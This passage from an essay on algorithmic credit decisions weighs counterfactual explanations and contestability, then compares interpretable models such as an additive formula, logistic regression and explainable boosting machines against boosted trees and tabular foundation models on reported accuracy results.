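In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give a qualified defense of counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have altered the result. Much of the difference between their view and that of Freiesleben and colleagues comes from the standard of proof. Huang and Grote ask for enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to overturn the decision.

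Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set aside. Huang and Grote think a rejected job applicant should be able to contest the rejection if they would have got an interview had they been of a different race, even if race wasn't the primary reason. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to expose unlawful decisions by naming the main reason, because a protected trait can reverse a decision while contributing less than several other inputs.

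Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the company can choose a harmless one to disclose. Even an honest company would have a lot to check, since being a white man might have changed the result even if being white or being a man alone would not have. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. They would limit the number of questions, since unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They think letting people check their records directly is an easier way to find errors in a file.

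The two papers disagree about what counterfactuals prove but recommend similar access. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to see their own data and test alternative inputs, and argue that the GDPR may already entitle them to do so. Stewart notes that even with access, a challenge can fail because there is nowhere to bring it, no standard for judging it, or no remedy. All six cases against online platforms in Stewart's survey failed despite full scrutiny of the algorithms, because a US statute, Section 230, shielded the platforms from liability.

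### Requiring interpretable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models, which people can understand directly, instead of explaining complicated ones afterward. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) summarizes the case that interpretable models are often preferable when the stakes are high, because after-the-fact explanations may not match how a model works.

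Being able to read a model doesn't settle which input dominates, though. Our credit formula fits on one line, and it still has no rule for dividing the 24 joint points. To avoid that problem, the lender would need an additive formula. The one that best fits the original eight scores, counting each equally, is

score = 12A + 16B + 14C − 6

The additive formula's score is off by exactly 6 points for every applicant, which would matter if the lender used the score to set interest rates. But with a cut-off of 23, it refuses the same people as the original formula does at 20. The missed payment now contributes 16 points and the high balances 14, with no joint effect to divide. However, swapping those two values gives another additive formula that makes all the same decisions and puts the high balances first. The choice of which factor comes first is still arbitrary, but the lender makes it once,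 in the model, where anyone who reads the formula can see it.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they predict less accurately. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares logistic regression with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, which is 0.5 for guessing.

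| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets, cut to 750 records each | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Six large datasets, 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| The same six, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Logistic regression was clearly worse when there were many defaults, but it roughly matched CatBoost when data or defaults were scarce. It also predicted the overall default rate almost correctly on average, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets of the main comparison. A lender can often correct this bias afterward.

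An explainable boosting machine is an interpretable alternative to logistic regression. It adds up a separate curve for each input, usually with some extra terms for pairs. Those terms are joint effects, but they are visible and can be described that way in a letter. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard covering 51 datasets, not limited to credit. The ratings imply that an explainable boosting machine would beat CatBoost on about 30 percent of datasets, and the leading foundation model on about 2 percent. Its average shortfall from the best method on each dataset was 21 percent, compared with 17 percent for CatBoost and 4 percent for the leader. Choosing an interpretable model therefore meant a fairly small loss of performance relative to boosted trees, but a larger one relative to the newest models.

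The accuracy lost by using a simpler model also varies from one problem to another. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that, on LendingClub loans, an interpretable model with a few inputs performed about as well as a black-box model with all of them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much accuracy complex ones add.

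Regulators could require that comparison before a lender uses a complex model for credit decisions. This seems better than a blanket ban, because a less accurate model also harms applicants by refusing some who would have repaid. But if joint effects barely improve accuracy on a lender's own applicants, the lender would have little reason to use a model that contains them.
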